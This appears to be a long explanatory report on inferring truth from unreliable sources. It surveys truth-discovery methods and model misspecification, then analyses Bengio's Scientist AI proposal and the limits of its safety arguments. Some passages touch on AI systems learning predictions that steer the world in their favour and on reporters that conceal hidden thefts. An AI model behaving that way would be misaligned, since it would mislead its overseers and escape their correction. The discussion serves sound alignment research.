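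This works only if the sources have the same error rates on checkable and uncheckable claims. Suppose they assert true claims with probability 0.8 and false ones with probability 0.3 when somebody can check, but with probabilities 0.3 and 0.8 when nobody can. The reports on the two kinds of claims look alike, so a model that assumes constant rates will fit all the available data, including every check. But it will give an uncheckable claim a probability of 0.95 when it should be 0.05. The owners of the SmartVault had the same problem, because their two reporters differed only on thefts the owners couldn't see.

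A complete reversal is an extreme case, but error rates can still differ between checkable and uncheckable claims. Claims are often uncheckable because they are hard, and people make different mistakes on hard questions, as the engineer did with subtle faults in code. Researchers could look for such differences in claims that people couldn't check when they made them but have since settled, such as the existence of Neptune. That would be useful evidence, though claims that remain uncheckable may differ from these.

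### Copying and popular errors

The independence assumption can also fail. If the second and third sources copied the first, their reports add no evidence, and the probability that the claim is true falls from 0.95 to

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.3) ≈ 0.73.

If we thought there was an even chance that they had copied, it would be 0.80.

Unlike the swap, copying leaves traces in the reports. Our three independent sources would be unanimous on 44.5 per cent of claims, whereas a source and its two copiers are unanimous on all of them. But a model that assumes independence can still fit the copied reports exactly, with 55 per cent of claims true and all three sources infallible. Because this fit attributes the unanimity to accuracy rather than copying, it gives the claim a probability of 1, when the correct figure is 0.73.

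A popular misconception has a similar effect even if no source copies another. Suppose the sources assert popular claims with probability 0.8 and unpopular ones with probability 0.3, whether or not the claims are true. Half of all claims are popular, and popularity is independent of truth. The reports will have the same distribution as in the original example, and EM will again find a hidden variable with two values, but this variable will be popularity. The three assertions make it 95 per cent likely that the claim is popular, while the probability that it is true remains 0.5.

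| How the three assertions came about | Probability that the claim is true | Probability that an independent fourth source asserts it |
|---|---|---|
| Independent sources, usually right | 0.95 | 0.775 |
| Independent sources, usually wrong | 0.05 | 0.775 |
| Independent sources that respond only to popularity | 0.50 | 0.775 |
| One source, usually right, and two copiers | 0.73 | 0.66 |

In the brain example, suppose we treat the 100 recorded answers as independent reports with rates of 0.8 and 0.3. The 70 people who said "yes" then outweigh the 30 who didn't by about 30 trillion to one, so the model would be practically certain of the false claim that people use only a tenth of their brains. Predicting the answers would have given 0.7, which is much less wrong.

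We could give the model two hidden variables, one for truth and one for popularity. That gives four classes of claims, and five independent sources are usually enough to recover the rates. But we still couldn't tell from the reports which class is which, and there are 24 ways to assign the names. The problem is worse if the sources respond only to popularity, because true and false claims of equal popularity then produce identical reports. Allman and colleagues point out that when two classes have identical distributions, the data determine only their combined share. We therefore couldn't tell which popular claims are true, however many such sources we had.

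### An application to the web

In *Knowledge-Based Trust* (2015), Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues at Google applied these ideas to the web. They wanted to judge websites by the accuracy of their facts instead of by their popularity. Sixteen programs had extracted 2.8 billion statements from more than two billion pages. Each statement had a subject, a predicate and an object, such as "Barack Obama, nationality, USA". The researchers used the statements to estimate the trustworthiness of 119 million pages and 5.6 million websites.

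The method resembles EM. It starts by giving every source an accuracy of 0.8, calculates the probability of each possible value of a fact, and then resets each source's accuracy to the average probability of the facts it provides. It repeats these steps until the figures settle. The starting value assumes that sources are mostly right, and so does the treatment of errors, which spreads a source's mistakes evenly over the possible wrong values. With ten wrong values, a source of accuracy 0.8 gives any particular one with probability 0.02, so agreement between independent sources is strong evidence of truth. The assumption of evenly spread mistakes fails when many sources make the same one.

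The extraction programs also make mistakes, and more often than the pages do. In one of the paper's examples, four pages give Obama's nationality as American, two give it as Kenyan, and two give none. Five programs of varying quality read these pages and extract "American" 12 times and "Kenyan" 12 times, so a simple count would be a tie. Dong and colleagues therefore add a second layer of hidden variables for whether a page really contains the statement. Because the better programs tend to agree with one another, the model can attribute many of the Kenyan answers to extraction errors.

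To test the results, the researchers used Freebase, a public database of facts, together with rules that exclude impossible statements, such as an athlete weighing over 1,000 pounds. They could then label 1.3 billion statements as true or false, and 11.5 per cent were true. With the default starting values, the two-layer model had an average squared error of 0.105. Giving every statement a probability of 0.115 would produce a slightly lower error, about 0.102, though the comparison is rough because the model gave probabilities for only 85 per cent of the statements. The model was much better at ranking true statements above false ones. It scored 0.44 on a standard measure of this, the area under the precision-recall curve, compared with about 0.12 for a random ranking.

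Setting the starting accuracies from the known answers instead lowered the squared error to 0.054 and raised the ranking score to 0.69. But both the starting values and the test relied on Freebase, so the gain may be smaller for facts that no database contains. The researchers could use Freebase to judge only 26 per cent of the extracted statements. They also treated the sources as independent. Earlier work had found ways to detect copying between sources, but Dong and colleagues described scaling these methods to billions of web sources as an open problem.

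### Good predictions from a wrong model

A model is misspecified if none of its possible settings matches the process that produced the data. Models that ignore copying or treat popularity as truth are misspecified. Steinhardt explains in *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* that, under some technical conditions, fitting a well-specified model to enough data recovers the right values. With a misspecified model, good predictions don't guarantee that the hidden variables are right. His example is a model of what drinks people buy, with a hidden variable called "utility". If the model leaves out the weather, it may attribute a taste for cold drinks to something else that varies with the temperature. The variable may then not match the buyer's actual utility, and a variable called "truth" may fail to match the truth in the same way.

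Steinhardt and Evans apply this to inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer people's goals from their actions. A person might spend 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which she enjoys boring tasks would predict her actions correctly 99 per cent of the time. A model that includes her goal could reach 100 per cent, but a small error in how it represents her plan could bring it below 99. Choosing the model that predicts better could then mean choosing the one that is wrong about what she wants.

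In another of their examples, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it until the last. Their first model assumes that she acts rationally apart from some random noise. After she has waited six days, it assigns a very high probability to her not caring about the work. When she does the work on day nine, the model attributes all her behaviour to noise, and its estimate returns almost to where it started. A second model allows for the possibility that she gives too much weight to the present, as procrastinators do, and it never assigns a high probability to her not caring. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) finds more generally that very mild misspecification sometimes causes very large errors in the inferred goals.

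Steinhardt and Evans point out that in language modelling, simple models based on sequences of words had predicted text better than models built on grammatical trees, although linguists had good reasons to believe in the trees. So the right explanation may not win in the end by predicting the details better, though they consider it reasonable to expect that it would. A capable system might keep trying new models until it found one that was well specified. That would help with copying, which leaves traces, but not with the swap, because both readings there belong to the same well-specified model.

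Steinhardt suggests judging hidden variables by how well they predict in many different situations, including ones that didn't occur. For example, if sources had to examine the evidence for themselves, their reports might start to follow what is true instead of what is popular, and a model that had confused the two would predict those reports badly. But he concedes that it is unclear how to train a system this way, since we don't usually observe what would have happened.

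### Separating goals from mistakes

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue that we can't infer what people want by choosing the simplest of several explanations that fit the data equally well, as scientists often do. They describe a person by a reward function R, which measures how good each action is in each situation, and a planner p, which turns the reward into behaviour and contains all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer who sees only the behaviour p(R) has to work out both R and p.

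Without further assumptions, any reward is consistent with the observed behaviour, because some planner would turn that reward into that behaviour. Someone who eats well may want to be healthy and plan sensibly, or want to be ill and plan extremely badly. In general, if a planner p and a reward R together fit the behaviour, so do −p and −R, in which the person has the opposite goals but plans as if those goals were reversed. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Reversing both signs adds only a few instructions, so the two pairs are about equally simple.

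Simplicity may even favour absurd answers. One such answer gives the person a reward of 1 for whatever she actually does and 0 for everything else, with a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, which implies that she never makes a mistake. Another gives her no preferences and a planner that produces her behaviour regardless. Both are only slightly more complex than a description of the behaviour itself. No planner and reward that fit the behaviour can be much simpler than that description, because the behaviour can be computed from them.

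These results depend on using a "reasonable" programming language, in which operations such as reversing a sign are short. One could design a language that gives the sensible answer the shortest description, but only by already knowing that answer. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a sensible account of human goals and biases is more complicated than the absurd ones. They point to the amount of detail such an account would need, including how strongly each bias affects each decision, and to the long failure to find a simple theory of human rationality. They conclude that observers need "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. People must share some of these assumptions already, since they often agree about one another's goals.

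The reversed pair has the same structure as the swap. If we replace the reward with the facts and the planner with the way people come to make claims, then "people are mostly right" is about as simple as "people are mostly wrong". The account in which nobody ever makes a mistake corresponds to one in which whatever people say is true. Armstrong and Mindermann don't prove anything about facts, though, and facts may be easier to infer than goals. A person's goals affect the data only through her behaviour, but facts can affect it in other ways. For example, a missing diamond also changes the reading on a scale under the pedestal. An account that reverses people's reports about diamonds has to explain that reading too, so simplicity may favour the right account. This doesn't help with claims whose only trace in the data is what people wrote about them.

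## The Scientist AI proposal: separating claims from facts in the training data

Most of what people write can't be checked against a direct measurement, so an AI system has to infer whether a claim is true from who made it and how well it fits with the rest of the data. The Scientist AI is the most detailed current plan for training a system to do this. Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award in 2018, leads the work at LawZero, a non-profit organisation he founded in Montreal.

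### From what people would say to what is true

In their February 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues write that they care less about whether someone would say X than about whether X is true. They argue that a system can be well calibrated about what people would say and still give the wrong probability that X is true, and they illustrate this with football forecasts. A professional pundit may understate his confidence to protect his reputation, while someone who knows nothing about football may be certain that the team with the star player will win. Suppose the team wins 80 per cent of such matches, but the pundit puts its chances at 60 per cent and the novice at 100. A system that predicts the pundit's words perfectly will output 60 per cent, and one that predicts the novice's will output 100. To output 80 per cent, either system would have to predict the result of the match instead of what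 someone says about it.

To fix this, the paper treats the truth of a statement as an unobserved cause of people saying it. A world model generates theories that would explain the data, and an inference machine uses those theories to estimate the probability of an answer to a question.

Both components work with statements instead of strings of words. "It will rain tomorrow", "Expect rain tomorrow" and "Tomorrow will be wet" are different strings, and a language model divides its probability among them, so each may get a low probability even if rain is nearly certain. The statement that it will rain has a single probability, however anyone words it. Statements can also be steps in an argument. If the first step is true with probability 0.9, and the second is true with probability 0.8 given the first, both are true with probability 0.72. Multiplying a language model's word probabilities instead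 gives the probability that somebody would write the argument down.

Bengio's later talks describe how to mark whether a sentence in the training data states a fact or reports what someone said. In his October 2025 slides, *A Safety Case for the Scientist AI*, Bengio (2025) writes verified facts as "X is true" and opinions as "someone wrote X", and calls the result "truthified" data. In another talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, he explains that this "truthification pipeline" would turn the same data that companies use for their most advanced models into statements that are all true. A proven theorem could be stated as a fact, but a tweet, or even a claim in a scientific paper, would be recorded only as something that someone wrote.

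The 2026 papers call this step contextualization. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with Ptolemy's claim that the Sun revolves around the Earth. The claim is false, but it is true that Ptolemy wrote it. The paper also describes a hypothetical engineering team whose report uses Newtonian mechanics to calculate a satellite's path. The record of what the team did is accurate whether or not relativity matters for that satellite. If the satellite later strays from the predicted path, the record is evidence about the team's method as well as about the satellite.

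### Turning text into records

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* sets out the fullest version of the design. Its basic unit is the statement, a piece of language or code that describes a definite property of the world. Each statement has a variable that equals 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030" is a statement, although nobody knows yet whether it is true.

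The dataset is a list of statements that someone has observed to be true, and each record has one of two forms. A factual observation gives a directly measured value, a program's output, or a proven statement. A communication act records that a named source said something, along with the venue and date. Anything that isn't clearly a factual observation is recorded as a communication act. The source details later let the system learn which sources are reliable.

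| Raw text | What the dataset records | What remains to be inferred |
|---|---|---|
| "The Earth is constantly accelerating upward at 9.8 m/s²" | The Flat Earth Society's FAQ stated this in 2025 | Whether the Earth is accelerating upward |
| "The Sun revolves around the Earth" | Ptolemy wrote this | Whether the Sun revolves around the Earth |
| "Hello!" | Yoshua Bengio said "Hello!" | Perhaps why he said it, but there is no claim to assess |
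| "Red is the best color" | Yoshua Bengio said "Red is the best color" | Perhaps whether he prefers red |
| A program's output | The output, as a fact | Nothing about the output itself |

"Hello!" is neither true nor false, so it can't be a statement, but the record that Bengio said it can be. "Red is the best color" is harder because it expresses a preference in the grammar of a claim about the world. The paper converts it in one passage to the table's record that Bengio said it, and in another to "Yoshua prefers the color red over others". The second version assumes more because it goes beyond a remark somebody could hear to a state of mind, and the paper classes thoughts and beliefs as unobservable. If Bengio was joking, the record that he said it would still be true, but the claim about his preference might not be.

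Contextualizing a sentence therefore requires deciding whether it makes a claim and, if so, whether anyone has verified that claim. The paper treats moral language the same way. People disagree about whether "torture is wrong" can be true or false in the way that a statement about the weather can, but everyone can agree that a particular person said it. The paper's arguments for accuracy cover only claims with a definite truth value, and they don't guarantee that the system would converge on moral truth.

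What counts as a fact also depends on judgement. The paper gives "The Earth orbits the Sun" as an example of a verified fact, although this is a conclusion from many measurements rather than a measurement, computation or proof. Elsewhere it says that scientific theories should enter the training data as communication acts, so that the system is free to depart from the current consensus. But the designers may also choose some scientific statements to treat as facts.

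### Making the claim a hidden variable

Even if the records are labelled correctly, a system could learn to predict which sources say which things without ever assessing whether any of them are right. Requirement 4.6 is meant to prevent this. Whenever a communication act asserts a claim, the latent variables the system uses to explain the act must include the statement that the claim is true. In an interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Bengio described this step as forcing the network to commit to a probability for the claim, though not to its truth.

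A small example shows how training can then adjust the probability of something that nobody recorded. Take a claim with a prior probability of 0.5, and a source that asserts true claims with probability 0.8 and false ones with probability 0.3. The source asserts the claim. If q is the probability that the system gives to the claim, a standard loss from Bayesian statistics, the variational free energy, is

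q ln(q / 0.4) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q) / 0.15).

Here 0.4 is the probability that the claim is true and the source asserts it (0.5 × 0.8), and 0.15 is the probability that the claim is false and the source asserts it (0.5 × 0.3). The loss is 0.71 at q = 0.5 and 0.69 at q = 0.9. Its minimum is 0.60, at q = 0.73, which is the posterior probability by Bayes' rule. Calculating the loss requires knowing the prior and the two rates, but not whether the claim is true.

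If the source were equally likely to assert the claim whether or not it was true, both denominators would be 0.4 and the minimum would return to 0.5. The record would then have no effect on the claim's probability. The Scientist AI also has to learn these rates from the same data, so its answer depends on how it explains each source's behaviour.

### Two networks and one target

In the 2026 paper, the network that assigns probabilities is called the Predictor. It takes a context x and a statement y and returns Q(y | x), its estimate of the probability that y is true if x is. A second network, the Explainer, proposes which latent statements to consider. (Fornasiere and colleagues call the two the estimator and the generator.)

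There are far too many statements to consider them all, so the Explainer samples a small set of relevant ones for each query, sometimes with links showing which depends on which. The set must include the truth of the asserted claim (Requirement 4.6), and might also include the speaker's motives or a physical mechanism. The Explainer does not set the truth values of these statements, which are sampled from the Predictor's probabilities. During training, the loss on the query also adjusts the probabilities that the Predictor gives to these latent statements.

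The same procedure can improve an answer when the system is in use. The paper's example is a mathematical conjecture that is hard to judge directly from the axioms. The Explainer could suggest a sketch of a proof. Suppose the Predictor gives the sketch a probability of 0.9 of being valid, and the conjecture a probability of 1 if the sketch is valid and 0.5 if it isn't. The conjecture then gets

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95.

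The full system can average over several such sets of statements and show the user the ones it relied on.

Requirement 3.34 specifies what all this training should aim at. The objective, J, must be zero when the Predictor's answer to every query equals the Bayesian posterior, and greater than zero otherwise. In the paper's notation the posterior is

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ),

where P₀ is the prior and Dₙ is a fixed dataset of n records. For a single claim and a single source, the free energy above meets the requirement once we subtract its minimum of 0.60.

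The requirement specifies what J has to achieve but not its formula. One obvious candidate, the logarithmic score on the dataset's records, fails because every record is a true statement, so a Predictor that called every statement certain would score perfectly. Another, the Predictor's distance from the posterior, would satisfy the requirement in principle, but calculating the posterior over so many statements would take too much computation. Bengio and colleagues suggest building on generative flow networks, which learn to sample objects in proportion to a reward. If the reward for a theory is its prior probability multiplied by the likelihood of the data, the samples will follow the posterior without anyone having to sum these products over every possible theory.

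The prior assigns probabilities to causal models, which are in effect programs that specify how each variable's value depends on its causes and on chance. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* favours a prior that gives shorter programs more probability. If each extra bit halves the prior probability, a model that is 10 bits longer than another starts with about 1/1,000 of its probability, and the two become equally probable only if the data are about 1,000 times more probable under the longer model.

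According to the paper, this preference should favour models in which facts explain what people say. If a chemical compound has a certain property, that single fact can account for reports by many researchers in many languages. A model without it would have to account for each report separately, which takes more code. The paper lists this as an assumption, supported by informal argument, that designers should test in any real system.

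Several models will often remain plausible given the data. Fornasiere and colleagues say that the system should then average their predictions instead of picking one model or looking for an experiment to decide between them. For example, if two equally probable models give a drug a 0.9 and a 0.3 chance of working, the system should answer 0.6.

The design also keeps the dataset fixed during training, because if the consequences of a prediction could affect training, the system might learn to make predictions that change the world in its favour. The outcomes of published predictions therefore stay out of the current training run, although they can become ordinary records in the dataset for a later one. The 2026 paper also uses this restriction to derive a bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor.

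The restriction doesn't stop a forecast from changing what it forecasts, as a published election forecast can. For these cases, the Predictor has to learn to estimate how probable the result would be if the system published the figure q. Suppose a candidate's chance of winning would then be 0.4 + 0.4q. Publishing 0.5 would make the true chance 0.6, so the published figure would be wrong. The only figure that stays correct after publication is 2/3, since 0.4 + 0.4 × 2/3 = 2/3. A separate program around the Predictor decides what to publish, using explicit rules that people can audit.

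### The Flat Earth example from sentence to answer

The sentence about the Earth's upward acceleration comes from the Flat Earth Society's list of frequently asked questions. The society uses it to explain falling without the gravity of a round planet. If the ground were accelerating upward at 9.8 m/s², a dropped ball would seem to fall.

Contextualization turns the sentence into a record that the society's FAQ stated it in 2025. That record is true whether or not the sentence itself is true.

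During training, the system has to explain why this record exists. Requirement 4.6 adds a latent variable for the claim itself, that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward at 9.8 m/s². The Explainer might add that the FAQ's writers believe the Earth is flat, or that they need an account of falling objects that fits this belief. Bengio gave 80,000 Hours a similar explanation, that the people who say such things form a group that holds false beliefs for psychological and cultural reasons.

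The Predictor then assigns probabilities to these statements. Suppose that, given its writers' beliefs, the FAQ would include the sentence with probability 0.9 whether or not the Earth is accelerating. The record of the sentence then doesn't change the probability of the claim, which depends on the rest of the data. A dropped ball doesn't change it either, because the ball would fall the same way in either case. But instruments measure gravity at about 9.78 m/s² at the equator and 9.83 m/s² near the poles, whereas a rigid disc accelerating steadily upward would give the same reading everywhere. These measurements enter the dataset as facts and are strong evidence against the claim. The paper predicts that the claim's posterior probability will be negligible because the claim conflicts with most of the data.

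Finally, a user asks the Predictor about the claim. The answer should be close to 0 if she submits the claim in factual syntax, and close to 1 if she asks whether the society's FAQ makes it.

Fornasiere and colleagues would let members of the public ask questions only in factual syntax. They would also forbid questions about what agents would do. For example, "Factually, what would an expert chemist do to make this drug?" is in factual syntax, but a correct answer would be a set of instructions.

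For this approach to succeed, factual syntax must work even for subjects where the training data has hardly any verified facts, such as history or what people want. In an ordinary probabilistic model, a variable gets its meaning from examples in which its value is known. Bengio wants the words that name a variable to supply its meaning instead. The network would learn what a sentence describes from language as a whole, much as language models already do, and could then assess a sentence it had never seen labelled. The SmartVault's owners could never label a hidden theft, so in this design they would rely on "The diamond is on the pedestal" keeping the meaning it has everywhere else.

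Requirement 4.6 trains the network to do this. Even if every record about a historical event is a communication act, training makes the Predictor assign a probability, in factual syntax, to what each source claimed. The 2026 paper argues that it will be efficient for the network to use one representation for both the claim and the content of the utterance, because the same words express both. That representation then has to fit paraphrases, translations, contradictions and relevant measurements. The paper again treats it as an assumption that these constraints are enough to make the variable mean "true".

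### Comparison with predicting the next word

In the brain example, the 100 recorded answers make 0.7 the best probability of "yes" for a model that predicts text. The Scientist AI's dataset records the same answers as 100 communication acts. If a user asks whether another person from the same population would say "yes", the answer should still be about 0.7. But when the question is whether people use only a tenth of their brains, the target is the posterior probability that they do, which can be close to 0 if the system has learned from other evidence that the belief is a popular error.

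Bengio makes the same comparison in his talk. Asking what somebody would say gets the answer a language model would give, while asking about a factual claim gets an estimate of whether it is true.

Repetition also affects the two targets differently. Fornasiere and colleagues imagine someone flooding the internet with the sentence "the Earth is flat". If the sentence's share of the relevant text rose from 1 per cent to 90, the best probability for a model trained to predict that text to assign to it would rise by the same amount. Each new copy would also make the error harder to correct in later training. In a contextualized dataset, each copy is further evidence about the people who write such things, but it need not make the claim more probable. This holds as long as the system attributes the flood to something other than the shape of the Earth and doesn't count every copy as an independent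 report.

One might worry that a system trained in this way would lose some of the abilities that make language models useful. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* argues that it would not, because next-word prediction can in principle be recovered from the new target. Take a document that begins "The Earth is". For each possible next word, we can construct a statement about how the document continues. The statement for "flat" is true if the document continues with any text at all that starts with "flat". Its probability is therefore the sum of the probabilities of all such continuations:

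| Continuation of "The Earth is" | Probability |
|---|---|
| "flat." | 0.02 |
| "flat, according to the society." | 0.01 |
| All others starting with "flat" | 0.01 |
| **Next word is "flat"** | **0.04** |

Only one word can come next, so exactly one of these statements is true, and their probabilities add up to 1. These probabilities form the distribution that a language model learns to produce.

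The argument requires contextualization to add information to the text without removing any. For example, a record should quote Bengio as saying "Red is the best color", because recording only that he prefers red would lose his words. The paper presents the result as something an implementation would need to achieve, but doesn't test whether current training methods can achieve it. Recovering the distribution one word at a time could be slow even if the Predictor contained all the necessary information.

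The reverse is harder, because turning a forecast of what people will say into the probability that a claim is true requires knowing those people's error rates, as with the three sources.

### How far the work has got

The 2026 paper lists requirements for contextualization but doesn't give a finished algorithm. The process has to be automatic because it must handle roughly the same text that companies use to train language models, and it may sometimes record something incorrectly. The paper recommends checking data quality and having the system answer more cautiously where such errors could be dangerous. Recording the wrong date for a communication act might do little harm, but a false claim in factual syntax would be worse because the system would treat it as true and adjust its other beliefs to fit.

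The paper also says that the Predictor should not start from a pretrained language model. Bengio and colleagues had already made this part of their long-term plan, arguing that training from scratch would avoid the tendency to imitate people. Fornasiere and colleagues add that a network with random initial settings starts with no coherent goals. For the short term, Bengio and colleagues proposed fine-tuning an existing model (training it further) to estimate the harm another AI system's actions might cause.

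Training a model from scratch is expensive, and the 2026 paper allows for a cheaper experiment. Researchers could fine-tune a pretrained language model on contextualized data with the new objective, then compare its safety and reasoning with those of ordinary models. A good result would be encouraging, but it would not show how much of that result came from the model's earlier training on human text, or whether factual syntax acquires the right meaning when a network learns it from scratch.

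In March 2026, Fornasiere and colleagues said that they were testing the components step by step and still had much to do. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the project would not take a decade, because it is close to current designs and can reuse their methods. The network architectures, gradient descent and raw text could stay much the same, but current methods don't supply the contextualizer or a practical form of J.

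The 2026 paper suggests several tests for a working system. Researchers could ask pairs of questions that differ only in whether they concern a fact or somebody's claim about it, and check that the answers differ where they should. They could rephrase or translate a factual question and check that the answer stays the same, or ask about contradictory statements and see whether the probabilities are compatible. They could also read the Explainer's proposals to see whether its explanations use facts about the world.

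When an audience member asked Bengio which part of the plan might prove hardest, he said the latent variables might drift away from the meanings of the words that name them. He had arguments that this shouldn't happen but couldn't completely rule it out. He suggested comparing the system's use of language with a normal language model's. This could reveal that "the Earth is flat" had come to mean something about continents. It would be less likely to reveal that "it is true that" had come to mean "well-informed people would say that", because the two agree on almost every question that people know how to check.

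## Whether the Scientist AI target is both precise and truthful

Text prediction has a precise target, but not a truthful one. The Scientist AI aims instead at the Bayesian posterior, which its designers hope is both precise and truthful. Both properties depend on a prior that nobody has yet written down, and truthfulness also depends on what the words in a question come to refer to.

### One posterior for each prior

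Once the prior, the class of causal models and the dataset are fixed, every question has exactly one right answer, unless it assumes something to which the prior and the records give zero probability, because Bayes' rule would then divide by zero. This holds even for things that nobody can observe. We may never learn whether Bengio was joking when he said that red is the best color, but "the posterior probability that he was joking is below 0.3" is a mathematical claim that is either true or false. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* relies on claims of this kind to argue that a well-trained Predictor can at least place such probabilities in the right interval.

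Very many priors fit the paper's description. Formally, a prior only has to give every causal model a probability above zero and treat the sources of random noise as independent. Bengio and colleagues add that it should be broad and neutral, for example by preferring short descriptions. But the length of a description depends on the programming language. Switching between two general-purpose languages changes that length by at most the length of a program that translates between them, but that program can be thousands of bits long.

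A gap of a few bits can matter. Suppose two causal models fit the records equally well, but a claim is true in only one of them. The model that makes the claim true is three bits shorter than the other in language A and three bits longer in language B. If each extra bit halves the prior probability, the odds on the claim start at 8 to 1 in A and 1 to 8 in B. Each new record that is twice as probable if the claim is true then doubles the odds in both languages.

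| New records that bear on the claim | Posterior with language A | Posterior with language B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.9999 | 0.99 |

Ten records almost remove the disagreement between the two answers. Without any records, they stay at 0.89 and 0.11 no matter how much data arrives about other things, and each is the exact posterior for its own prior.

The design requires the dataset, as it grows, to reveal everything about the causal model that observable variables could reveal. Even then, the data could not settle some differences between models. In a harmless example from Bengio and colleagues, no data can show whether an object's mass in kilograms determines its mass in pounds or the reverse. The prior can matter much more for people's intentions, thoughts and beliefs, which nobody can observe. Two reasonable priors may never lead to the same answer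 about whether a long-dead witness lied or made a mistake, or whether people are mostly right or mostly wrong on a subject where the only evidence is what they say.

A prior that treats all claims evenly will not treat all programs evenly, so calling the prior neutral doesn't settle these cases. Designers could train under several priors and compare the answers. If the answers to a question differ widely, the data don't settle it, and the system could report the range. This would multiply the compute needed for training and replace one precise number with an interval, but the interval would be more informative.

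### Computing a loss without labels

The free energy example showed how to train a network on the probability of a claim that nobody has labelled true or false. It covered one claim and one source, and used the prior and the source's two rates.

If the rates are unknown, we can exchange them. The minimum is again 0.60, but it now lies at 0.27 instead of 0.73. A loss that measures only how well an explanation fits the record can't choose between these answers, so it must also take account of how probable the rates are. Suppose the prior gives a probability of 0.9 to the source being usually right and 0.1 to the exchanged rates. The posterior probability of the claim is then

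0.9 × 0.73 + 0.1 × 0.27 ≈ 0.68.

So a missing label is no obstacle in principle, provided the prior covers the reliability of sources as well as the facts.

In practice, nobody can compute the posterior exactly, because the prior ranges over too many programs to add up all their contributions. Bengio and colleagues describe a training process that removes inconsistencies among the Predictor's answers. For example, the probability of rain should equal the probability of rain with clouds plus the probability of rain without them. But consistency alone can't identify the posterior. The answers 0.89 and 0.11 in the table come from two different priors, and each belongs to a consistent set of beliefs. The training objective J therefore has to measure the distance from the posterior of one particular prior, but J has no formula yet. In an actual training run, the answers to unsettled questions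 would probably depend partly on which functions the network learns most easily, and this would amount to a second prior that nobody chose.

Bengio and colleagues reply that their accuracy claims hold only in the limit of enough data and computation, and that before then the system should leave a safety margin. Suppose a guardrail is meant to block any action with more than a 1 per cent chance of harm, and the Predictor is known to be within half a percentage point of the posterior. The guardrail should block any action whose predicted chance of harm is above 0.5 per cent. This works if someone can bound the Predictor's error, but it is hard to see how to do that for questions on which nobody can calculate the posterior.

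### Faithful to the posterior or to the facts

The designers promise only that the Predictor will approximate the posterior, and they say the posterior itself can be wrong if there is too little data, the prior is bad or the model class leaves out the truth.

To rule out the last of these problems, Requirement 3.11 states that at least one causal model in the class must be correct. Bengio and colleagues support this by letting a model be any computer program. The class should then include every known scientific model, by the Church–Turing thesis that programs can carry out every effective calculation. This is a fair answer to the worry about misspecified models, but correctness is a demanding condition. The prior conditioned on a correct model must give the actual probability of every event, including which statements end up in the dataset. For example, people rarely write down that a bridge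 stayed up, so a prior that ignored this would overestimate how often bridges fall.

Even if a correct model exists, the posterior may need a lot of data before it favours that model. Suppose an accurate account of how rumours spread takes 10,000 more bits to describe than a crude one in which people report what they see. The data must then be 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ times more probable under the accurate account before the two accounts are equally probable. If the accurate account saves a hundredth of a bit on each record, a million records are enough, and the web contains far more. The system could also apply what it learns about rumours from well-documented topics to an obscure topic with only 200 records, as long as people make the same kinds of mistakes in both.

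The paper argues that the Predictor will approach the right verdict on statements that someone could in principle deduce from the observations, provided that the model class contains a correct model and the data are informative. It adds that most statements can't be deduced this way. Forecasts also require that every future event follow the same causal mechanism as some past event. This assumption is safe for eclipses but less safe for how people will react to an unprecedented technology.

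The paper also contains a proof that the Predictor will be "epistemically cautious". The definition compares the Predictor with the posterior, not with the truth. With a tolerance of 0.1, for example, the Predictor fails if it gives a statement a probability above 0.95 when the posterior is below 0.9, or below 0.05 when the posterior is above 0.1. By Proposition 4.14, such failures become vanishingly rare as training continues. This follows from Assumption 4.13, which is that training converges, so that gaps of any fixed size between the Predictor and the posterior become vanishingly rare among the questions users ask, because every failure involves a gap of more than 0.05.

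The assumption takes for granted nearly everything we would want to know. It applies to the questions users will ask, which may differ from those in training, and it still allows overconfident answers to rare questions. Bengio and colleagues compare such answers to a well-established theory that fails when tested under new conditions. If a bad prior raised the posterior for the brain claim to 0.99, a Predictor that answered 0.99 would still count as cautious.

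Bengio and colleagues' safety theorem has the same limit. Under the theorem, a Predictor is dangerous if using it would raise the probability of a specified harm too far, as calculated from the posterior. If a solvent causes cancer after thirty years but has left no trace in the data, a Predictor that approved it would not count as dangerous. They say their theorems don't settle whether the posterior captures the relevant hazards.

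### Ulcers and the shortest explanation

Much therefore depends on whether the posterior will correct an error that nearly everybody shares. The designers' main reason for optimism is Assumption 4.10, that the most probable causal models will typically use facts to explain what people say. They argue that such models need less code and also match the order of causes, since facts generally lead to people's beliefs, which lead to what they say. Facts also constrain one another, because contradictory claims can't both be true even though people can make both. Evidence about one fact therefore affects the probability of many others.

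This gives us reason to expect facts in the explanation, but they could be the wrong facts. For much of the twentieth century, most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and excess acid. We now know that a bacterium, *Helicobacter pylori*, causes a large share of them. Suppose a dataset contains 10,000 medical texts that blame stress, and no other evidence. In one model, stress causes ulcers, and doctors noticed this and wrote it down. In a rival model, a bacterium causes ulcers, and the model must also describe how doctors came to blame stress. If that description takes 200 extra bits, the rival starts out about 10⁻⁶⁰ times as probable as the first model. The texts don't change this ratio, because both models predict them equally well. Assumption 4.10 holds, since each explanation centres on a medical fact, but almost all the posterior probability goes to the wrong explanation.

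Suppose the data also include measurements, such as biopsies that contain the bacterium and patients who recover after taking antibiotics, and that each is four times as probable under the bacterial model. Each measurement is then worth two bits. A hundred of them cancel the 200 bits, and another ten make the bacterial model about a million times more probable than its rival, so 110 measurements outweigh 10,000 texts. A system trained to predict medical texts would still mostly give stress as the cause.

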